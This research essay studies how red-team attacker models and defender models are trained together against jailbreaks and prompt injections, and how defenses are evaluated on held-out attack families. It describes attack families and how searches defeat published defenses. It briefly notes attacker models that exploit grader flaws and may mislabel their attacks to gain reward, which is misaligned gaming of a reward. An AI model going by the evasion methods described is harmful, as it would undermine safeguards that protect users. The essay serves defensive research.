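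A strong defender may provide some of the same benefit as a pool. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against a relatively strong model produced attacks that worked better on models the attacker had not trained against. However, the attacker they trained against GPT-4.1 still converged on crime novels, so attacks can transfer well without being varied.

A flaw in the grader acts like a weakness shared by every defender, because the same grader scores them all. Adding defenders therefore can't discourage attacks that exploit the flaw. In one GPT-Red scenario, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

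A developer can estimate G before training with a pool by running a labeled set of attacks on each candidate defender. If one attack family has the highest success rate against every defender, the developer should patch that weakness or choose other defenders. Even when G is large, variety is limited because an attacker needs only one good family per defender. Attacks tailored to other defenders may also always fail on the model that the developer plans to deploy, in which case training on them won't improve that model.

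### Keeping old attackers or old attacks

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) tests the simplest pool of attackers. Its system, ARLAS, trains an agent against all previous checkpoints of the attacker to prevent the cycles described in the previous section. On BrowserGym and AgentDojo, two sets of agent tasks, attacks succeeded much less often against the trained agent than against the original model, and the trained agent completed more tasks. This shows that the whole method works, but not how much the old checkpoints contributed.

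Storing attacks is more common than storing attackers. Some systems replay past failures, such as *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), and others keep a growing collection of attacks. For example, *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) starts with a bank of prompts from WildJailbreak and adds new ones from the attacker over four rounds of training.

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, combine an archive of attacks with a reward for variety. Their grid has 12 risk categories and 10 attack styles, and the attacker names its category and style before writing each attack. The coverage reward is

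R = max(0, increase in the archive's entropy / largest increase available from any cell).

An attack from the rarest cell earns about 1, and one from an overrepresented cell earns 0. Dividing by the largest possible increase keeps the reward from shrinking as the archive grows. Failed attacks earn half the coverage reward, so the attacker can still gain some reward from rare attacks that don't work. It could also label its usual attack with a rare style. Yu and colleagues try to limit this mislabeling by first training the attacker on correctly labeled examples, and they audit the labels afterwards.

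The table compares attacks from the last 15 steps of training with those in the final archive. The last column converts entropy H into e^H, the number of equally common cells that would have the same entropy.

| Source of attacks | Share of cells used | Entropy | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC*'s attacker | 46% | 3.38 | 29 |
| Yu and colleagues' attacker | 88% | 3.46 | 32 |
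| Yu and colleagues' archive | 100% | 4.30 | 74 |

The new attacker used almost twice as many cells as *MAGIC*'s, but its attacks were hardly more evenly spread, so most of the extra cells must have been rare. The archive was far more varied than either attacker, which is a good reason to train the defender on past attacks even when the attacker already has a novelty reward. *MAGIC*'s attacker doesn't output names for its strategies, so the two attackers' labels come from different sources, and small differences between the attackers mean little.

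The program also uses the archive to choose which attacks to replay. It counts each attack's successes s and failures f, and estimates its chance of success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). A new attack starts with one success, for an estimate of 0.67. Before every round, the program reduces both counts by 10% so that old results matter less. It then draws a random value for each attack from the range of success rates that its counts make plausible, and replays the attacks with the highest values. This favors attacks that keep working but still replays some whose success rate is uncertain.

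The program deletes an attack when its estimate drops below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. Suppose the defender blocks a new attack once in each of the next two rounds. The estimate falls to 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 and then to 1.81/4.71 = 0.38, with counts of 2.71 in total, so the program deletes the attack. But the defender might later become vulnerable to it again, which replay is supposed to prevent. This problem wasn't visible in Yu and colleagues' run, where attacks from earlier rounds succeeded less than 2% of the time against later defenders. A developer could still keep the deleted attacks and regularly test the defender on them.

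The attackers' results on four models they had not trained against show another danger of using a single opponent. *MAGIC*'s attacker succeeded 44% of the time after 150 steps but 14% after 300, below the untrained attacker's 33%. The success rate of Yu and colleagues' attacker rose from 63% to 68%. In a test with five automated attackers and unmodified requests, attacks also succeeded less often against their defenders than against *MAGIC*'s, by 4 to 11 percentage points on average. The two systems differ in the attacker's preparation, its reward and the use of replay, so these comparisons don't show which change helped.

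### Four designs at equal compute

| Pool | Main cost | Examples in language models | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several attackers | Less practice for each | Ma and colleagues, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | They are weak or learn the same trick |
| One attacker with varied instructions | Checking that it follows them | Yu and colleagues, *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | It ignores the instructions |
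| Past attackers | Less new data for the current attacker | ARLAS, Ma and colleagues | All share the same habits |
| Several defenders | Memory, and training if they also learn | Wallace and colleagues, Ma and colleagues | They share a weakness |

Researchers have tried all four designs in language models. None of these studies compares the designs on the same budget, but their results allow some rough estimates.

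**Several attackers.** With a fixed budget, each extra attacker leaves less training for the others. A budget of 24 updates, for example, gives three attackers 8 each. In Tava's three co-training runs, the attackers' first attempts succeeded on an average of 27% of behaviors after 8 updates and 73% after 24. They also kept about 90% of their original spread after 8 updates, compared with 62% after 24. A group of attackers can therefore look varied simply because each has had little training, so a fair comparison has to match success rates as well as compute.

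*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* splits its attackers by style because a style is usually easy to carry over to new risk categories. Its four attackers each train for 5,000 steps, which makes 20,000 attacker updates in total. The natural control is one attacker that trains for 20,000 steps and receives all 11 styles as instructions. Separate attackers would be justified if learning one style made an attacker worse at another.

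**Training one attacker with varied instructions** needs the least training of these designs, because everything the attacker learns about one kind of attack can help with the others. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains one attacker to pursue goals described in ordinary language. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responded well to examples and general guidance about strategy, and they see a varied attacker as a way to avoid training many specialists. But instructions alone are not enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a style to follow, and its attacks still became less varied. The reward has to depend on whether a judge finds that the finished attack uses the requested method, not on the attacker's own label.

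**Past attackers.** Saved attackers need no further training. If they supply half of the attacks on the defender, the defender still writes the same number of replies, but the current attacker gets only half as many results to learn from. How useful saved attackers are depends on how much the attacker has changed, because, like replayed attacks, they can only bring back families of attacks that some earlier version used.

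Using several frozen defenders adds little computation if each attack goes to only one of them, though the developer needs enough memory to run them all. Letting the attacker test drafts adds much more computation. If it tries ten before submitting an attack, each training example takes eleven defender runs instead of one. Training several defenders at once also splits the defender's share of the budget among them. If an equilibrium mixture chooses the opponents, the pool may be effectively smaller, since *Code-Space Response Oracles* suggests that such mixtures often put most of their weight on the newest opponent.

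With a small budget, I would start with one attacker, reward it for using the attack families specified in its instructions, and save its checkpoints and successful attacks. I would then add a few frozen defenders that fail against different families. Separate attackers make the most sense when the single attacker repeatedly fails to follow some of its instructions, or when the developer can start them from different base models.

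## Testing defenders on attack families they have not seen

A defender that blocks new prompts from its own attacker may have learned to stop only the kinds of attack that attacker produces. To find out whether training protects against other kinds, a developer has to keep whole attack families out of training and test on them. Few published evaluations keep the test families fully separate from the training data.

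### What to hold out

The developer should label the attacks by family, remove every attack in one family from training, and test the defender on that family. The usual test set is instead a random sample of the attack prompts. If 60% of the collection presents the request as part of a novel, about 60% of the test prompts will too, and a defender can do well by recognizing that framing.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes such a test for a detector of attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions. The attacks come from four sources. Each round excludes one source from the training set and from the validation set, which is used to choose settings, then tests the detector on attacks from that source. The harmless prompts are also split into separate training, validation and test sets. On average, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks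 from the excluded source, with no false alarms. However, attacks from all four sources have the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognize requests for hidden instructions, whatever the method. Different sources can also use the same trick, so the test attacks may resemble ones in the training set.

A defender can also learn to recognize a particular request instead of an attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) reports that in one of twelve jailbreak families in a public collection, all prompts contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the string of characters after it. The study therefore rebuilt the family with 850 different requests and tested those requests with and without the added strings. If a detector flags the requests just as often without the strings, it is reacting to the requests.

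Target behaviors and environments (the tools, files and tasks that an agent works with) therefore each need their own split. Suppose a defender blocks 95% of familiar attacks, 93% when only the target behavior is new, 91% when only the environment is new, and 60% when only the attack family is new. The developer then knows that the defender's main weakness is new attack families, which a single test that changed all three could not show.

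Holding out a family is harder when the attacker is still learning, because it may rediscover the family. The developer has to label finished attacks during training, discard those in the held-out family before the defender sees them, and give the attacker no reward for them. Holding out a broad group, such as all attacks that claim false authority, is also safer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding varied jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which could help even if the attacker still produces only a narrow range of attacks. But if those sources include "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, for example, the DAN benchmark no longer tests the defender on an unseen family.

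### A leave-one-family-out table

Suppose a developer sorts attacks into four families and trains five defenders on 900 attacks each. Four of them each train on 300 attacks from each of three families, with a different family left out each time. The fifth trains on 225 attacks from each of the four families. The table shows invented attack success rates (ASRs) on each family, along with the over-refusal of the defender trained without that family.

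| Held-out family | Original defender | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four | Over-refusal without this family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 60% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| False authority | 50% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Format transformation | 40% | 34% | 4% | 4% |
| Contextual manipulation | 30% | 7% | 5% | 19% |
| **Average** | **45%** | **17%** | **5%** | **8%** |

One way to summarize a row is to divide the improvement without the family by the improvement with it:

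transfer = (original ASR − ASR without the family) / (original ASR − ASR with all families).

Transfer for role play is (60 − 12)/(60 − 6) = 89%. For format transformation, it is (40 − 34)/(40 − 4) = 17%, so training on the other families gave almost no protection. This failure isn't visible in the average ASR of 17%, so any report should give the result for the worst family alongside the average. Contextual manipulation has the highest transfer, 92%, but that defender refuses 19% of harmless requests, so it may just be refusing more requests of every kind. For prompt injections, the developer should report how many user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

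The defender trained on all four families shows whether a defender can learn to resist each family. If format transformation also had a 34% ASR against it, the problem would lie in the training method or the data, not in generalization.

Each defender trains on the same number of attacks because a larger collection could help even if it were no more varied. A comparison of two attackers needs the same control, so the developer can draw equal numbers of successful attacks from both, preferably on the same tasks, and repeat the draw and the training with several seeds.

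*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an example of how much the ranking of safeguards can depend on the attack. Attacks from a genetic search got past a safeguard called the guard 3% of the time, and past a prompt that encourages refusal 75% of the time. Attacks from a search driven by a language model got past the guard 19% of the time and the prompt 7% of the time, so the guard looks far better in the first test and worse in the second. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidates per target behavior, compared with 24 for the other search, so the results don't show which search is stronger. But the extra candidates cannot explain why the guard failed more often against the search that tried fewer.

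### Why fixed attacks are not enough

A leave-one-family-out test covers only the families that the developer thought to list, and an adaptive attack can find others. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations. They used gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, and chose the attacks that seemed most likely to work against each defense. The ASR exceeded 90% against most of the defenses.

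Three of the 12 defenses involved training the model on collected or generated attacks. Against one of these, Meta-SecAlign, a benchmark's fixed prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time and automated search succeeded 96% of the time. On a selected group of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because attacks can fool automatic judges as well as defenders.

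They compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to its pixels. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of changes, or on weak ones, soon failed against adaptive attacks. They became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for harmful changes, and only to the kinds of change that the search allowed.

This history favors co-training over training on a fixed collection of attacks. It also shows the risk of narrow attackers, since a defender can't be expected to resist kinds of attack that its attacker never tries. Image researchers had fast, reliable algorithms for finding harmful changes. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still outperform them, so the search inside a co-training loop is much weaker for language models. Champion-level Go programs are vulnerable to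 attack, which shows that strong average performance doesn't make up for a weak search.

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which He and colleagues separate. An attacker can know how a defense works and plan around it, or it can revise its attack after seeing how the defender responds. A thorough test includes both, with a stated limit on the attacker's queries. The developer should also label successful attacks by family, to distinguish incomplete training on families in the training data from a failure to generalize to new ones. The attacker used for the final test should be kept out of training so that it remains an independent check.

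### Does a more successful attacker produce a better defender?

He et al.'s comparison of PISmith with RL-Hammer follows part of this protocol. Both attackers trained on tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark for AI agents, and the defenders then faced 40 tasks from AgentDojo. The tasks are different, but the benchmarks share some tools and have similar attack goals, such as sending money to the attacker.

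He and colleagues trained defenders in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent learns to act on an attacked task as it did on the same task without the attack. In reinforcement learning (RL), it earns a reward of 1 if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise. They then tested each defender against three attacks: ChatInject, which uses fixed injections, and two searches, TAP and GENETIC, which tried up to about 250 injections per task. TAP branches out from its most promising drafts, while GENETIC mutates drafts stored in a grid.

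PISmith succeeded on about twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer against Qwen3-4B, but RL training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender. The table gives the worst-case result for every setup, which is the highest of the three ASRs, as the number of tasks out of 40 on which the attack succeeded. It also includes PIPETTE-Red, the attacker rewarded for new strategies.

| Defender and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
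|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Only one of the four comparisons between PISmith and RL-Hammer shows a large difference. The differences in the others come from one or two tasks, and one of them favors PISmith. On Llama, the two attackers also had almost equal success in training, at 27% and 25% of tasks, so those comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of attack success.

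The gap of eight tasks could partly be chance. Both defenders faced the same 40 tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on which tasks each one failed. If the defender with 19 failures failed all 11 tasks that the other did, then it alone failed eight tasks and the other alone failed none. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 128 comparisons. If both failed only five of the same tasks, then one alone failed 14 and the other alone failed six, and a gap at least that large would happen by chance about once in nine comparisons. Neither calculation allows for variation between training runs.

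The defenders also differ in how many harmless tasks they finish. Of 97 such tasks in AgentDojo, the Qwen agent trained with RL on PISmith's attacks finished 59, and the one trained on RL-Hammer's finished 53. An agent that finishes fewer tasks may also carry out fewer injections simply because it does less. This is a bigger concern for the Llama agents trained with SFT. They finished only 15 or 16 harmless tasks, compared with 39 before training, so their low ASRs are poor evidence of a good defense.

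So a more successful attacker need not produce a better defender, but the evidence that it produces a worse one is weak.

### PIPETTE's attacks with ordinary training

Defenders trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks had the lowest worst-case ASR in all four setups, with three to six fewer failures than those trained on the better of the other two collections. The defender training was the same in each row, so PIPETTE's own training method can't explain these gains. In three setups, the defender trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks also finished the most harmless tasks. In the fourth, it finished 58, one fewer than the defender trained on PISmith's attacks, so the defenders didn't become safer by doing less.

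It is less clear that variety made the difference. PIPETTE-Red also collected the most injections, with 8,299 successes against Qwen3-4B, and He and colleagues did not equalize the number of injections across attackers. Volume alone probably doesn't explain the result, since PISmith had 86% as many injections but produced a much weaker defender with RL. But the differences in preparation and practice noted earlier could also have contributed.

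The three test attacks may not all come from unseen families. ChatInject resembles one of the simple injections used to prepare PIPETTE-Red. TAP and GENETIC can write any kind of injection, including kinds the defender was trained against, so they test whether an attacker can still get through, but not whether the defense generalizes to a particular new method.

### How PIPETTE trains the defender

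The ordinary RL reward is 0 both when an agent carries out the injected task and when it ignores the injection but stops before finishing the user's task, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes. PIPETTE-Blue, the defender half of the system, changes the training in three ways to address this.

1. **It teaches the agent to make two checks.** Before acting, the agent checks whether the latest tool output contains instructions, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. The untrained agent writes examples of this reasoning when prompted, and He and colleagues fine-tune it on 384 of them.
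2. **It rewards the checks during RL.** The agent trains on attacked tasks, with harmless tasks making up a quarter of the total. A language model judges whether the agent made both checks, and the agent earns a partial reward for them besides the reward for the outcome.
3. **It scores individual tokens.** After the agent has written its reasoning and actions, the program computes how probable each token would have been with either of two notes in front of it. One note quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it. The other quotes the injection and tells the agent to follow it.

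The score for a token y is

s(y) = log(π(y | note to ignore) / π(y | note to follow)).

The program subtracts the batch average from this score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the advantage for the whole attempt. Suppose the batch average is 0 and a token that begins the injected action has a probability of 0.02 with the first note and 0.40 with the other. Its score is ln(0.05) ≈ −3, which the limit raises to −2, so its advantage falls by 0.2. A token that continues the user's task, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, has a score of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so its advantage rises by about 0.07. The agent can therefore learn from both good and bad steps within one attempt.

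An ablation on Qwen3-4B keeps PIPETTE-Red's attacks fixed and changes only the defender's training. The attacks in this test are 420 ChatInject injections.

| Defender training | ASR | User tasks finished under attack | Harmless tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

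Most of the gain in robustness comes from the outcome reward alone. The two checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task despite the injection. The token scores raise the number of harmless tasks finished from 59 to 63 out of 97. The agent finished 60 before any training, and a gain of three is too small to count as a real improvement. Since ChatInject is a fixed attack, the ablation doesn't show how much each part helps against an attacker that can revise its injections.

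### The complete system under search

The next table compares the complete PIPETTE system with two other trained defenses, Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD, on the models their developers released them for. The TAP and GENETIC columns count successful attacks on the same 40 tasks. The fixed-attack column averages over five kinds of prewritten injection.

| Model | Defense | TAP | GENETIC | Fixed attacks | Harmless tasks finished |
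|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3 | 7 | 13.5% | 40% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 | 0.8% | 30% |
| | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 | 17.7% | 94% |
| | SecOPD | 6 | 12 | 0.5% | 85% |
| | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's original training | 20 | 37 | 47.3% | 51% |
| | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 | 2.2% | 49% |

On Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally strong against fixed attacks, but GENETIC succeeds on 12 tasks against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE. However, the agent finished the user's task less often with PIPETTE. Under GENETIC, it did so 36 times out of 40, compared with 39 without the defense, and under TAP it did so 35 times.

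These results support the complete system but don't show how much of its advantage comes from varied attacks, because the competing defenses used different attacks and training. On Llama, both parts of PIPETTE seem to help. Replacing RL-Hammer's attacks with PIPETTE-Red's reduced the worst-case count from 10 to 4 under ordinary RL, and the complete system had a count of 1 across the two searches.

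The low counts also depend on the strength of the searches. The attacker and judge models used by He and colleagues had only 4 billion parameters. Their GENETIC search succeeded on 5 of 40 tasks against Meta-SecAlign, whereas the search by Nasr and colleagues had an ASR of 96% against a model with that defense on the same benchmark. The tasks differed and the models may have too, but a stronger attacker would probably also succeed more often against PIPETTE. Neither search received instructions about how PIPETTE works. An attacker who knew about the two checks might try to make the injected task look like a necessary part of the user's task.

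Fixed attacks had already succeeded against Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so the tasks are not a random sample. The counts are useful for comparing defenses on vulnerable tasks, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks would succeed in general. Testing all 420 pairs of user task and injected task could have taken more than 200,000 agent runs for each defender.

### What GPT-5.6's tests held out

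OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an attacker it trained through self-play. Wallace and colleagues report several held-out tests of GPT-5.6, which differ in what was new to the defender.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What was held out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | GPT-Red | The more successful half of its attacks | Blocked more than 50% |
| New datasets and coding tasks | Mainly GPT-Red | Environments | Blocked more than 50%, and up to 89% |
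| Simulated contest | GPT-Red, revising its attacks | Scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| Public contest from 2025 | People | Attacks by human authors | Blocked all |
| Imitated reasoning | A specialized attacker | Individual attacks | Blocked 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The test with strong attacks is demanding, because GPT-5.6 was trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. But both halves come from the same attacker and probably share many methods. The coding tasks test generalization to a domain absent from robustness training, which is a new environment but not necessarily a new attack family.

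GPT-Red also imitates the defender's own reasoning, so attacks that do this are not an unseen family either. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% shows that a defender can learn to resist a very effective family once it trains against that family. Four other collections of direct injections, including one assembled from many earlier runs, also came from OpenAI's attackers.

The results on human attacks are the best evidence that GPT-5.6's robustness generalizes beyond GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks, and a person found that the one apparent success was a grading error. However, these are fixed attacks from an earlier contest, and some may use the same methods as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues don't separate the familiar attack families from the unfamiliar ones. GPT-5.6 also did better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, another set of human attacks, which came from an online game.

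OpenAI could run a more direct test, because some of its attackers specialize in one family, such as imitated reasoning, false system messages or ambiguous edge cases. It could train one defender with attacks from a family and another without them, then compare the two on that family. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 can't replace this test, because the models differ in much more than their attack data.

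### Variety against quantity

PIPETTE's dictionary of strategies builds on *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 jailbreak study by Dabas and colleagues. The PIPETTE paper, by He and colleagues, cites that study and the GFlowNet work of Lee and colleagues for the claim that robustness to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks and not just on their number. PIPETTE's results are consistent with this claim but don't test it, because the attack collections differ in both variety and number.

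*ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a counterexample. Its defense leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of a text. The defense has only about ten thousand parameters, and in the main experiment it was trained on just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts.

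Each defender trained on 15 harmful prompts. Some trained only on plain harmful requests, some only on jailbreaks written by people, and some only on GCG attacks, which add an optimized string of characters to the request. Others trained on five prompts of each kind. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) averaged over five models.

| Harmful training prompts | All nine kinds of attack | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Over-refusal |
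|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 28.8% | 42.8% | 30.5% | 51.1% | 8.6% |
| 15 plain requests | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 10.3% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 1.7% | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 2.8% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 5 of each | 3.4% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 10.1% |

Defenders trained on plain requests blocked 96.4% of attacks, about the same as the 96.6% blocked by those trained on the mixture. The mixture-trained defenders did worse against human-written jailbreaks, even though the mixture included five of them, but most of that difference comes from two of the five models. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone gave the best average and protected well against PAIR, which also disguises requests in ordinary language. So with very little data, the choice of family mattered more than the number of families.

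Increasing the mixture from 15 harmful prompts to 60 also reduced the average ASR, from 3.4% to about 1%, although over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 13.0%. The training method also matters. Standard fine-tuning of all the weights on the smaller mixture blocked 96.1% of attacks, but the models then answered only 24.6% of ordinary harmless instructions.

This comparison equalizes the number of training prompts, which the PIPETTE study does not. But seven of the nine kinds of attack are similar. Six use optimized strings of characters, and the other is the plain request. The harmful request is still readable when a string is added, so a defender that learns to refuse plain requests more firmly may resist all seven. The results are much weaker evidence about translations, ciphers or prompt injections. They also may not apply to a defender that updates all its weights, because the defense tested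 here has too few parameters to memorize much.

The averages in the table come from fixed attacks. GCG's ASR rose from 4.4% to 11.1% when Obidov and colleagues ran it directly against the defenders trained on plain requests, and PAIR's rose from 6.2% to 18.5% when they let it revise its prompts in response to those defenders. Testing only with fixed attacks would have underestimated the remaining risk.

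None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of a trained attacker's diversity. A cleaner experiment would label one large pool of successful attacks by family and draw four training sets from it, with 500 attacks from two families, 500 from eight, 2,000 from two, and 2,000 from eight. The sets should have the same mix of tasks, their attacks should succeed equally often against the original defender, and none should include the test families. Repeating the experiment with different families would keep one especially useful family from determining the result. If training on 500 attacks from eight families protected the defender better than training on 2,000 from two, variety would matter more than quantity, at least at that scale.

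The test also needs more than 40 tasks. If two defenders face separate sets of tasks, a researcher needs about 200 tasks per defender to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between ASRs of 20% and 10% at the 5% significance level. Testing both defenders on the same tasks can reduce that number, but the researcher would still need several training runs to separate the effect of the data from chance.
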